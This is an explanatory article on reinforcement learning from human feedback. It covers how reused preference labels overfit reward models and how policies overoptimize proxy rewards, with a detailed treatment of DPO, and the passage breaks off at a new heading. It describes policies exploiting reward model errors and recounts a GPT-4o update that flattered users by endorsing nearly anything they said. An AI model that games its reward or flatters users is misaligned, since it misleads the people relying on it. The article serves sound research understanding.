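# Reusing scarce human feedback many times and the risk of overfitting reward signals

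## Preference labels, reward models and the forms of reuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare two outputs and record which one is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF has since become a routine stage in making chatbots.

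Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use each one many times. This reuse can overfit the reward model to quirks in a small set of judgments, and it gives the system being trained many chances to find outputs that score well for bad reasons. The term "reuse" covers at least five different practices, and how serious the risk is depends on which one developers use.

### From comparisons to scores

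A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and answered in three to five seconds. Text takes longer to judge. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Any two of these contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so a single label is a noisy measurement.

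Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human label costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the crowdworker bill from an earlier data collection, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples collected, and the result covers only annotators' pay. They paid one to two cents for each pair that one language model wrote and another judged. Prices for human work vary with the task, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

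Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, swapping the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. No label contains such a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It gives each response a positive strength s and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

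P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

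Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels probable. For a label with winner w and loser l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). This equals 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by two points, and 2.13 when the loser leads by two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, and a raw score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The textbook therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to.

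The loss on a preference label never quite reaches zero, so a reward model can always lower it by widening the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, even if the labeler made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95% however wide the gap grows.

### Optimizing the policy

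The policy is the system trained on these scores. For a chatbot, it is a language model that starts as a copy of a reference policy, normally a model already trained to imitate example answers. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

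Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over prompts x and responses y that the policy π writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree. At 5 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the price per nat; Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

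Best-of-n sampling is a simpler procedure that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. But KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, and a small change can be harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase the divergence without affecting reward.

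### A gold reward model in place of people

Having people judge a policy's responses at every stage of training would show whether it has really improved, but it would cost far more than the original labels did. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they set aside 10% for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels. They then optimized the policy against the proxy reward only, while also recording the gold reward. The gold reward is the truth by definition in this setting, and measuring it costs almost nothing. Typically the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward rises and later falls.

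The simulation is cleaner than real labeling. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, so their labels contained no disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup with open models and flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate human annotators. Random flips still understate the problem of human error, which may consistently favor longer or more flattering answers. The gold model is also a neural network of the same general kind as the proxies, so comparing their scores will not reveal weaknesses they share.

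### Five forms of reuse

The simplest form of reuse is making *repeated passes* over the labels when training the reward model. A pass, or epoch, is one complete run through the training set, in which each label contributes to one update of the network's weights. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass, and Coste and colleagues made five. Text can also repeat within a single pass. When a labeler ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over shuffled comparisons trains the network on the same response eight times. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by processing all comparisons from one ranking together.

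*Reward queries* come afterwards, during policy training. The reward model scores every response the policy writes, and every score depends on the same labels. The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it learns nothing further from the labels, but training relies repeatedly on what it has already learned. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions and used the learned reward for the rest.

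The number of queries per label varies widely. Ouyang and colleagues trained their policies on 256,000 responses after collecting rankings for 33,000 prompts. The rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed, so the policies made roughly one query per label, or fewer. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so the label count overstates the amount of independent feedback. In their largest best-of-n test, Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with reward models trained on 46,000 labels, which is about 270 queries per label for each reward model.

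A project that collects labels over several rounds usually also has *carried-over labels* from earlier rounds. Christiano and colleagues kept refitting their reward function to all the comparisons gathered so far, while the policy that had produced the early clips kept changing. Meta collected labels for its chat models in weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that commercial suppliers also deliver weekly, and that a relatively small contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Lambert adds that developers want labels on the outputs of the model they are currently training, or of a closely related one. An old label still accurately records what someone thought of two responses, but the current policy may no longer write anything like either of them.

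Another form of reuse is *repeated updates on the same prompts or sampled responses*, which are the policy's own training data. The policy can return to a prompt and generate new responses, or it can take several gradient updates on responses it has already generated. Ouyang and colleagues drew 256,000 responses from about 31,000 prompts, or about eight responses per prompt, and trained on each batch of responses once. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics, repeated its prompts more, with 15 epochs over 5,000 prompts, and also used each batch of responses once. This form of reuse can occur without any human labels, since the prompts carry none. Taking more updates per batch raises the replay ratio, the term in deep reinforcement learning for the number of gradient updates per step of new experience.

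The last form of reuse, *repeated consultation of held-out labels*, is easy to overlook because it happens outside the training set. Developers set some labels aside to check the reward model, and they consult these labels again whenever they use the result to make a choice, such as how many passes to run, which learning rate to keep, or which checkpoint to deploy. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e, about 37%, of the data for each reward network. They tuned the regularization, a penalty on large weights, so that the loss on these held-back labels stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. No network trains on the held-out labels, but each decision that depends on them fits the pipeline slightly to their chance peculiarities, and after many decisions they no longer give an independent check.

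### One project's account

Suppose a team buys 20,000 labels for training at $1.30 each, for a total of $26,000. Training the reward model takes two passes over them, or 40,000 label uses. The policy then generates eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts. That makes 800,000 reward queries, or 40 per label.

People could in principle have judged those responses directly, but the 400,000 pairwise comparisons would have cost $520,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and at that pace the job would take two and a half to four years. The table covers the other forms of reuse, using some plausible assumptions.

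| Form of reuse | Count in this project | What changes with each repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the labels | 2 per label | The reward model's weights |
| Reward queries | 40 per label | The policy, through the scores |
| Carried-over labels | All 20,000, if a second round of labeling keeps them | The next reward model |
| Updates on sampled responses | 1 per response; 4 would make 3.2 million uses with no new queries | The policy's weights |
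| Held-out labels | 30 per label, if the team compares 30 reward models on an extra 2,000 labels | The team's choice of model |

The 2 passes and the 40 queries per label are not comparable, because a second pass changes the reward model, while any number of queries leaves it unchanged. Queries matter only through how the policy uses the scores. At the same 40 queries per label, a larger β would keep the policy closer to the reference policy. The ratio is useful for seeing how much weight a few judgments carry, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the policy has been optimized against them.

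### Overfitting and overoptimization

Reusing human feedback can lead to two failures that people often confuse, overfitting and overoptimization. Overfitting means that a model fits the accidents of its training labels, so its predictions on new labels of the same kind get worse. It can be detected by collecting more labels from the same source. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward up past the point where the gold reward starts to fall. Detecting it requires using people or a gold model to evaluate the responses that the policy produces as training goes on.

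The second failure appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the reward included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, so only expert testers noticed that something felt off.

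Overfitting a reward model can lead to overoptimization, because it can introduce errors that a policy then exploits. Lambert separates the two a little too sharply by calling overoptimization a problem of measurement, not of generalization. The causes of overoptimization Lambert lists elsewhere include estimation error, meaning a reward model that has overfitted its training set. Reward errors can also have other sources, and a policy can fail even when the reward is not faulty. Three cases show how overfitting and overoptimization differ.

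Suppose a reward model predicts held-out labels well but overrates one odd type of response by three points. The reference policy writes this type once in 10,000 responses. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 responses, so it will probably include none of this type, and the measured accuracy will be excellent. Yet a policy that learns to write only this type has a KL divergence of just log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty is 0.18 points, against a gain of nearly three. The policy has left the range of the data, and the gold reward can collapse without any sign of overfitting on held-out labels.

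More labels would eventually correct this particular error, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even an unlimited supply may not be enough. A network that cannot represent human preferences exactly must fit some responses less well than others, and training on the reference policy's responses favors accuracy where those responses are common. Once the policy moves, different weights would generally predict preferences better, but training on more data from the reference policy will not find them. In their toy problem, the policy picks a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked the starting policy's choices accurately but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and optimizing against it raised the true reward at first and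 then lowered it. The argument depends on the network being too limited. If it could represent the true preferences exactly, unlimited labels covering every kind of response would leave no errors for the policy to exploit.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study regret, the amount of true reward that a policy misses compared with the best available policy. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret in the worst case, but an error that only appears low on the data does not. They attribute this mainly to the shift in distribution during policy optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, attributes the difficulty to the fact that developers first estimate the objective from data and then optimize it adaptively, which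 changes the data that matter.

A reward model can memorize its labels and still rank new responses well. If labelers agree about 73% of the time, a model that reproduces 99% of its training labels must have memorized many individual verdicts, including mistaken ones. If it also predicts 72% of fresh labels, it does about as well as another labeler would. The gap between 99% and 72% proves that the model memorized labels, but to show that this did harm, one would have to show that an earlier version of the model predicted fresh labels better.

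Whether a reward model appears overfitted can depend on the metric. Suppose a model orders 75 of 100 fresh pairs correctly, and the two scores in every pair differ by 1.1 points. Its average loss is 0.56. Further training widens every gap to 4.4 points without changing any ordering. Accuracy stays at 75%, but the loss nearly doubles to 1.11 because the model now gives the worse answer a much higher score in the other 25 pairs. The loss therefore indicates overfitting that the accuracy does not show. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between metrics in models trained to imitate human demonstrations. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, yet training for more epochs improved both the models' reward scores and people's ratings of their answers.

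Stretched scores can still cause problems during policy training. Multiplying every reward by four without changing β has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by four, so the policy will drift further from the reference policy than the developers intended. Rescaling the rewards beforehand prevents this. Christiano and colleagues routinely normalized their rewards to a constant standard deviation.

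The remaining case needs no reward model. Suppose a policy trains on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program that always checks the final answer correctly. After a dozen visits to each problem, the policy may have memorized answers instead of learning methods. The proxy and gold rewards still agree on those problems, so there is no overoptimization, but on new problems the policy may be no better than before, or worse. This is overfitting to reused prompts rather than to reused labels. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning favors whichever behavior earns the most reward on the training prompts. The training reward can't distinguish between two behaviors that earn the same amount on those prompts, even if they differ completely on others.

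Memorization of the training prompts can look like overoptimization on a graph, because the training reward climbs while quality on new prompts declines. The two can be distinguished by also scoring the policy's responses to the training prompts with the gold reward. If the gold reward falls on the training prompts too, the policy is exploiting the proxy, and better labels or a tighter KL penalty may help. If it keeps rising on the training prompts and falls only on new ones, the policy has memorized and needs more prompts.

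## Repeated passes over the same labels in reward model training

Most developers stop training a reward model after one pass over their preference labels. This practice dates back to InstructGPT, where even one pass overfitted the reward model until Ouyang and colleagues began processing all comparisons from the same ranking together.

Later work turned this observation into a general rule. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites it as evidence that the loss on test labels can rise after one pass. The Llama 2 developers made only one pass because longer training had led to overfitting in their earlier experiments, and Lambert writes in his textbook that one pass is the most common practice. Coste and colleagues, however, made five. The original observation is four years old and comes from a dataset whose comparisons overlapped heavily.

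Newer measurements mostly support the rule, but the damage is modest. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two collections of human labels and got the best validation results after the first pass on both. By the end of the third pass, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one collection and from 72% to 69% on the other. A reward model that loses two or three points of accuracy still orders most pairs as well as before. The bigger worry is the size of its errors on the remaining pairs, which accuracy does not measure.

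### Why the second pass differs from the first

Some labels are wrong, and a second pass gives them more influence. If every comparison has a right answer and labelers err independently, the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors implies that about 16% of labels are wrong. The strength of each label's update is proportional to the probability the network currently assigns to the response the labeler rejected. This probability starts at 0.5 for every label, so the wrong labels initially account for about 16% of the total update strength.

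Suppose the first pass teaches the network the general pattern, so that it scores the truly better response two points higher in every pair. A correct label then has a strength of 0.12 and a mistaken one 0.88, so mistaken labels account for nearly 60% of the total strength. Fresh labels would contain just as many mistakes, but these would fall on different pairs and largely cancel out. A second pass over the same labels repeats the same mistakes and moves the network closer to reproducing them.

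Zhu and colleagues study the problem in a multi-armed bandit, a choice among a fixed set of options, or "arms", each with its own reward. There is one prompt, each arm is a possible response, and the reward model is a table with one score per arm. In their main example, arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model arm 1 should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one comparison of arms 1 and 3.

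Ordinary training uses maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. This works well for the first pair. If arm 1 wins 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(731/269), or 1.0 point, which is correct. A wider gap would make the 731 wins more probable but the 269 losses less probable. Arms 1 and 3 were compared only once, so no opposing result limits the gap between winner and loser. The training loss for that comparison, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Arm 3 had a 27% chance of winning the comparison, and if it did, its fitted score is infinitely higher than arm 1's.

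A second comparison of the same pair helps only to a limited extent, because the two results agree 61% of the time, and when they do, the best-fitting gap is again infinite. Both results are wrong in 7% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. They take more than 500 comparisons and make the rare pair just rare enough to appear once on average. It appears exactly once with a probability of at least 36%, and arm 3 wins that comparison with a probability of at least 26%. There is therefore at least a 9% chance that the fitted scores' expected loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In that case, a policy that maximizes the fitted score chooses arm 3 and earns 0 instead of 1, so a single estimation error causes both overfitting and overoptimization. The risk grows with the number of arms. If 20 rarely compared arms each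 carried an independent 9% risk, at least one would mistakenly get an infinite score 85% of the time.

The theorem describes the end point of training, which a table of scores approaches very slowly. If two arms appear in one comparison and nowhere else, the gap between their scores needs about 140 passes to reach one point and about 7,600 to reach five, at the learning rate of 0.01 that Zhu and colleagues used in their simulations. A neural network widens the gap much faster because each update changes millions of weights, which together can move a score much further than a change to a single table entry. The bandit analysis therefore shows which labels are dangerous, but not how many passes are safe.

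This example also helps explain why stopping early works. If all scores start out equal, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. That net total is 461 for arm 1, even if it lost to arm 3, compared with 1 for arm 3 and −462 for arm 2, so the single label isn't enough to put arm 3 on top. But arms 2 and 3 are equally good, and arm 2 scores far lower only because it had more chances to lose. Stopping this early causes underfitting instead of overfitting. A real pass also takes many steps, about 300 for 40,000 labels in batches of 128.

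### Softening the labels

Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, makes it possible to continue past the first pass by changing the labels along the way. Each label starts at y = 1, which means full confidence in the recorded winner w over the loser l. After every pass, the algorithm updates it to

y ← (1 − b) · y + b · σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

which is a weighted average of the old label and the network's own probability that w is better. The constant b sets how fast the labels change. The next pass trains on the softened label with the loss

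−y · log σ(gap) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(gap)).

Once y is below 1, the best-fitting gap is finite. At y = 0.8, for example, it is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4 points.

The neural network experiments used b = 0.7. If the network gives the recorded winner a 90% chance after the first pass, the label falls only slightly, to 0.93. If the network gives the winner only a 30% chance, the label drops to 0.51 and carries almost no information. If the prediction is still 30% after the second pass, the label falls to 0.36 and now favors the response that the person rejected. The update is the same whether the labeler made a mistake, in which case it helps, or noticed something the network had not learned, in which case it does harm.

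In theory, the method works because scores and labels change at different speeds. When people have compared a pair many times, the scores change faster than the labels and settle near values that match the observed win rate before the labels have softened much. When a pair is rarely compared, the labels soften toward 0.5 first, so the gap between the scores stays close to its starting value of zero and the rare response gets an unremarkable score instead of an extreme one. The developer still has to stop training at some point. Zhu and colleagues prove that endless training would bring every label to 0.5 and make all scores equal. They also designed a variant that can converge to the true scores, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

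The theory does not carry over neatly to text, because people compare almost every pair of responses exactly once, so no pair is frequent in the sense used in the bandit setting. For a network, the number of *similar* pairs in the data matters instead, and the theorem does not cover how a network generalizes from one pair to another.

The method nevertheless worked in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues took prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and relabeled them with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They drew each label at random according to the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so in close pairs the response with the lower gold score was often labeled the winner, as happens with human labelers. They trained proxy reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes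 under ordinary training, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged.

Finally, they trained a small policy with PPO against each kind of reward model. The gold reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models, but kept growing with smoothed ones. For both methods they used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which in effect stopped the training of the ordinary reward models before overfitting set in. The policies overoptimized those models anyway, so stopping at the right pass is not enough to prevent overoptimization. The smoothed reward models could keep improving over further passes and led to better policies, so extra passes are not harmful in themselves.

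Part of the advantage may arise because softer labels produce smaller score gaps, which act like a heavier KL penalty when the KL coefficient is fixed (here at 0.001). Rescaling the scores of both reward models to the same spread would have separated this effect from the rest of the advantage.

In the same tests on a dataset of summaries, extra passes hardly reduced held-out accuracy, and the two methods produced reward models with similar loss and accuracy. The resulting policies still differed considerably in gold reward, which raises doubts about using held-out accuracy to predict policy quality.

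### What reward models memorize

Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to random variation in the labels, though they say bias may contribute. Verhoeven and colleagues provide evidence of bias. They measured counterfactual memorization, which for each pair is the average probability that reward models give to the recorded winner when trained on that pair, minus the average when trained without it. If the averages are 95% with the pair and 40% without it, the value is 0.55, meaning the models memorized this label and could not have inferred it from other pairs.

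To estimate this, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, starting from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They trained for three passes, although validation results were best with one, because memorization is easier to see in overtrained models. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a typical sign that a network has memorized individual examples. Strongly memorized pairs were rare, and the models predicted most pairs well whether or not they had trained on them.

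The PRISM dataset contains 57,900 pairs from people in 38 countries who chatted with 21 language models. The best predictor of memorization was which models had written the two responses. The reward models never received this information, but a response's style reveals which model wrote it. The reward models learned to favor the styles of certain models that people also tended to like. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models often memorized the pair, getting it right only if they had trained on it.

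The reward models also gave higher scores to longer and more complex answers by default, so they had to memorize cases where a person chose the simpler one. In some of the most strongly memorized pairs, the preferred response was a single word. The models gave higher scores to answers that complied with the request, too, so they had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal.

In the second dataset, Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the responses, so model identity could not serve as a shortcut. Instead, memorization was high for pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in English proficiency or topics and conclude that the networks memorized an artifact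 of how the data were collected. This conclusion is less convincing than the result for model identity because education and recruitment wave almost coincide in these data, so the cause could also be a real difference in what these users prefer.

The reward models also memorized pairs where people had a strong preference, though ideally they would learn general rules for those pairs and memorize the close ones. They were most confident on training pairs with a strong preference, but a strong preference helped them little when the pair was new. Widening the gap between the two scores on such pairs reliably lowers the training loss but teaches the network little else.

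All of these results are associations. The features that Verhoeven and colleagues examined explain 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. They trained only about 2% of the weights in each network to save computation. Earlier work found that this technique reduces memorization, so full training would probably produce more of it. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues did not train any policies, so they did not measure how much these shortcuts harm RLHF.

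Their findings do expose a weakness in label smoothing. If a network has learned to score longer answers higher, a label that favors a one-word answer looks like a mistake. Smoothing would then weaken the labels that could correct this bias. It should help against random labeling errors, but it could entrench a shortcut the network has already learned.

### Stretched scores and unfamiliar writers

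Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause of poor generalization inside the network. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer multiplies h by a list of weights W, which gives

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖·‖ is the norm, or length, of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space, and ψ is the angle between the two arrows. Training rewards wide gaps between winners and losers, and larger norms are one way to produce them. In their runs, ‖W‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. What grew during training was the distance between the hidden states of winners and losers, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that this growing spread is the main reason reward models do badly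 on unfamiliar data.

They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models and labeled by a gold reward model. They tested how well each reward model reproduced the gold model's ranking of new responses, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For one reward model with 3 billion parameters, τ was 0.705 on new prompts answered by the same 17 models. When four unfamiliar models wrote the answers, τ fell to 0.592 on the training prompts and 0.587 on new ones. New prompts made almost no further difference, so the drop came from the unfamiliar models. This fits the evidence from PRISM that reward models rely on the style of particular models. It is also a problem for RLHF, because training gradually makes the policy's responses less like those the reward model was trained on.

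The proposed remedy adds a small penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the square of the average score in each batch. It narrowed the spread of hidden-state norms and raised τ in the hardest test from 0.587 to 0.611. For the other three small models tested, the gain was between 0.001 and 0.022. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on extreme scores, but the formula depends only on the average, so scores of +10 and −10 in the same batch add no penalty. The penalty can restrain outliers that are mostly positive or mostly negative, but it is unclear why it reduces the spread more generally.

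Other tests mostly support the idea that stretched scores do harm. A loss designed to widen the gaps further made the reward models worse, and a loss that stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes helped. But dividing out the size of the scores gave the worst results, so the norms must carry some useful information. In an experiment with larger reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged at about 70%.

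The penalty also helped the policy. When Hong and colleagues trained a policy against the ordinary reward model, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training, whereas with the penalty it kept rising. They tracked how the score gaps grew as the reward model trained and did not compare reward models trained for different numbers of passes. Extra passes would plausibly widen the gaps further, but these experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from repetition.

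### How other kinds of training tolerate repetition

Developers repeat data much more freely when they pretrain language models to predict the next word, where a common rule of thumb allows about four passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that up to four passes over repeated data gave almost the same loss as fresh data, with diminishing returns after that. The rule does not mean that a fifth pass makes the model worse, only that repeated data is no longer nearly as good as new text.

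According to Zuo and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3 capped repetition at four to seven passes, and those of Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. SmolLM2, however, plateaued early when its developers repeated mathematics data about ten times. Zuo and colleagues also cite a 2025 theory by Yan and colleagues in which more passes remain useful when there is more unique data. If this also holds for preference labels, a limit found on one dataset would not apply to a dataset ten times its size.

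In their own experiments, Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 passes with 0.05 billion tokens of web text, about 125 passes with 0.15 billion, and about 175 with 0.8 billion. They explain that when more text separates two visits to the same example, the model forgets more of it and so can learn more from seeing it again. But the web text also made the data more varied, and this clearly mattered too, because adding just 6% of web text greatly improved results compared with mathematics alone, although it barely changed the time between visits.

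In a separate run, they measured how long the model kept an advantage on text it had already seen. Most of that advantage disappeared after 1 to 5 billion further tokens. A pass over preference labels is far shorter. Even if every response in PRISM ran to Verhoeven and colleagues' limit of 1,400 tokens, a pass would cover only about 160 million tokens. Training therefore probably repeats each label long before the reward model has forgotten it. The comparison is rough because network size and learning rate also affect forgetting.

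A more basic difference is how much information each example provides. A 300-token response gives a language model 300 predictions to learn from, each with tens of thousands of possible answers. A preference label records a choice between two responses, so it contains at most one bit of information. If 16% of labels are wrong, each contains only about 0.36 bits about the right answer, and 20,000 labels contain less than a kilobyte about what people prefer. Even the reduced set of weights that Verhoeven and colleagues trained had 22.5 million parameters, which is more than enough to memorize every label. The responses are also hundreds of words long, so they have many accidental features that the model could associate with each label.

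A language model that memorizes a worked solution at least learns phrases and steps it can use elsewhere, whereas a reward model that memorizes a mistaken label learns nothing useful about other pairs.

Developers also use the two kinds of model differently. A chatbot can become overconfident about its next word and still write well, which would explain why extra passes over demonstrations improved Ouyang and colleagues' models. A reward model produces only scores, and a policy trained with PPO responds to the size of the gaps between them as well as their order, so overconfidence in the reward model can mislead policy training. Best-of-n sampling is less sensitive, because stretching all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which response scores highest.

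### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates how the number of reward model passes affects the final policy. Zhu and colleagues trained policies only against the best checkpoint of each method. Verhoeven and colleagues compared one pass with three but did not train policies against the resulting reward models. Hong and colleagues varied the loss function.

A direct test would train reward models for one, two, three and five passes on the same labels, starting from the same network. Each would need its own complete learning rate schedule, because a five-pass run stopped after one pass would end at a higher learning rate than a run planned for one pass. The experimenters would rescale the reward models' scores to the same spread, train policies against each model, and compare the gold reward at equal KL divergence. They would also need several random seeds, since the difference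 between one and three passes might be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same settings.

Until someone runs that test, one pass is a sensible default for ordinary training on hard labels, though the evidence for it comes mainly from validation results. A developer who wants more passes should check validation loss as well as accuracy after each one. The policy experiments give no reason to expect that choosing the right number of passes will prevent overoptimization.

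## Training the policy directly on the labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model or new responses, so a developer can't check a reward model's scores before training the policy against them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it spread quickly because it needs only a simple classification loss. It was still a training stage for the open OLMo 3 models, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

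### From the KL penalty to a loss on labels

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any scoring function r, the policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This works because the objective for a prompt equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, and that divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical for text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the score:

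r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the policy in training for π* turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

−log σ(β · log[π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)] − β · log[π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)]).

The quantity β · log[π/π_ref] is a response's implied reward. Every implied reward is zero at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy. At β = 0.1, for the winner's implied reward to exceed the loser's by two points, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If both responses have 300 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the winner, and lower that of each token in the loser, by about 3%.

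Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Mistaken labels gain influence as the policy learns the general pattern, as they do in reward model training.

In DPO, each update to the implied reward also changes the policy's behavior. Inserting the implied reward into the formula for π* gives back the current policy, so the policy is always fully optimized against its own implied reward. With PPO, a developer can stop training before the policy fully exploits a flawed reward model. DPO has no such intermediate stage, so an error in fitting the labels immediately becomes an error in the policy's output. Passes over the labels and optimization of the policy are separate forms of reuse in ordinary RLHF, but in DPO they are the same process.

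Training the policy directly on the labels also makes overoptimization harder to detect. The average implied reward of the policy's own responses is exactly β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, so a rise in this reward shows only that the policy has moved further from the reference. Someone has to judge the responses to find out whether they have improved.

### One pair, one label

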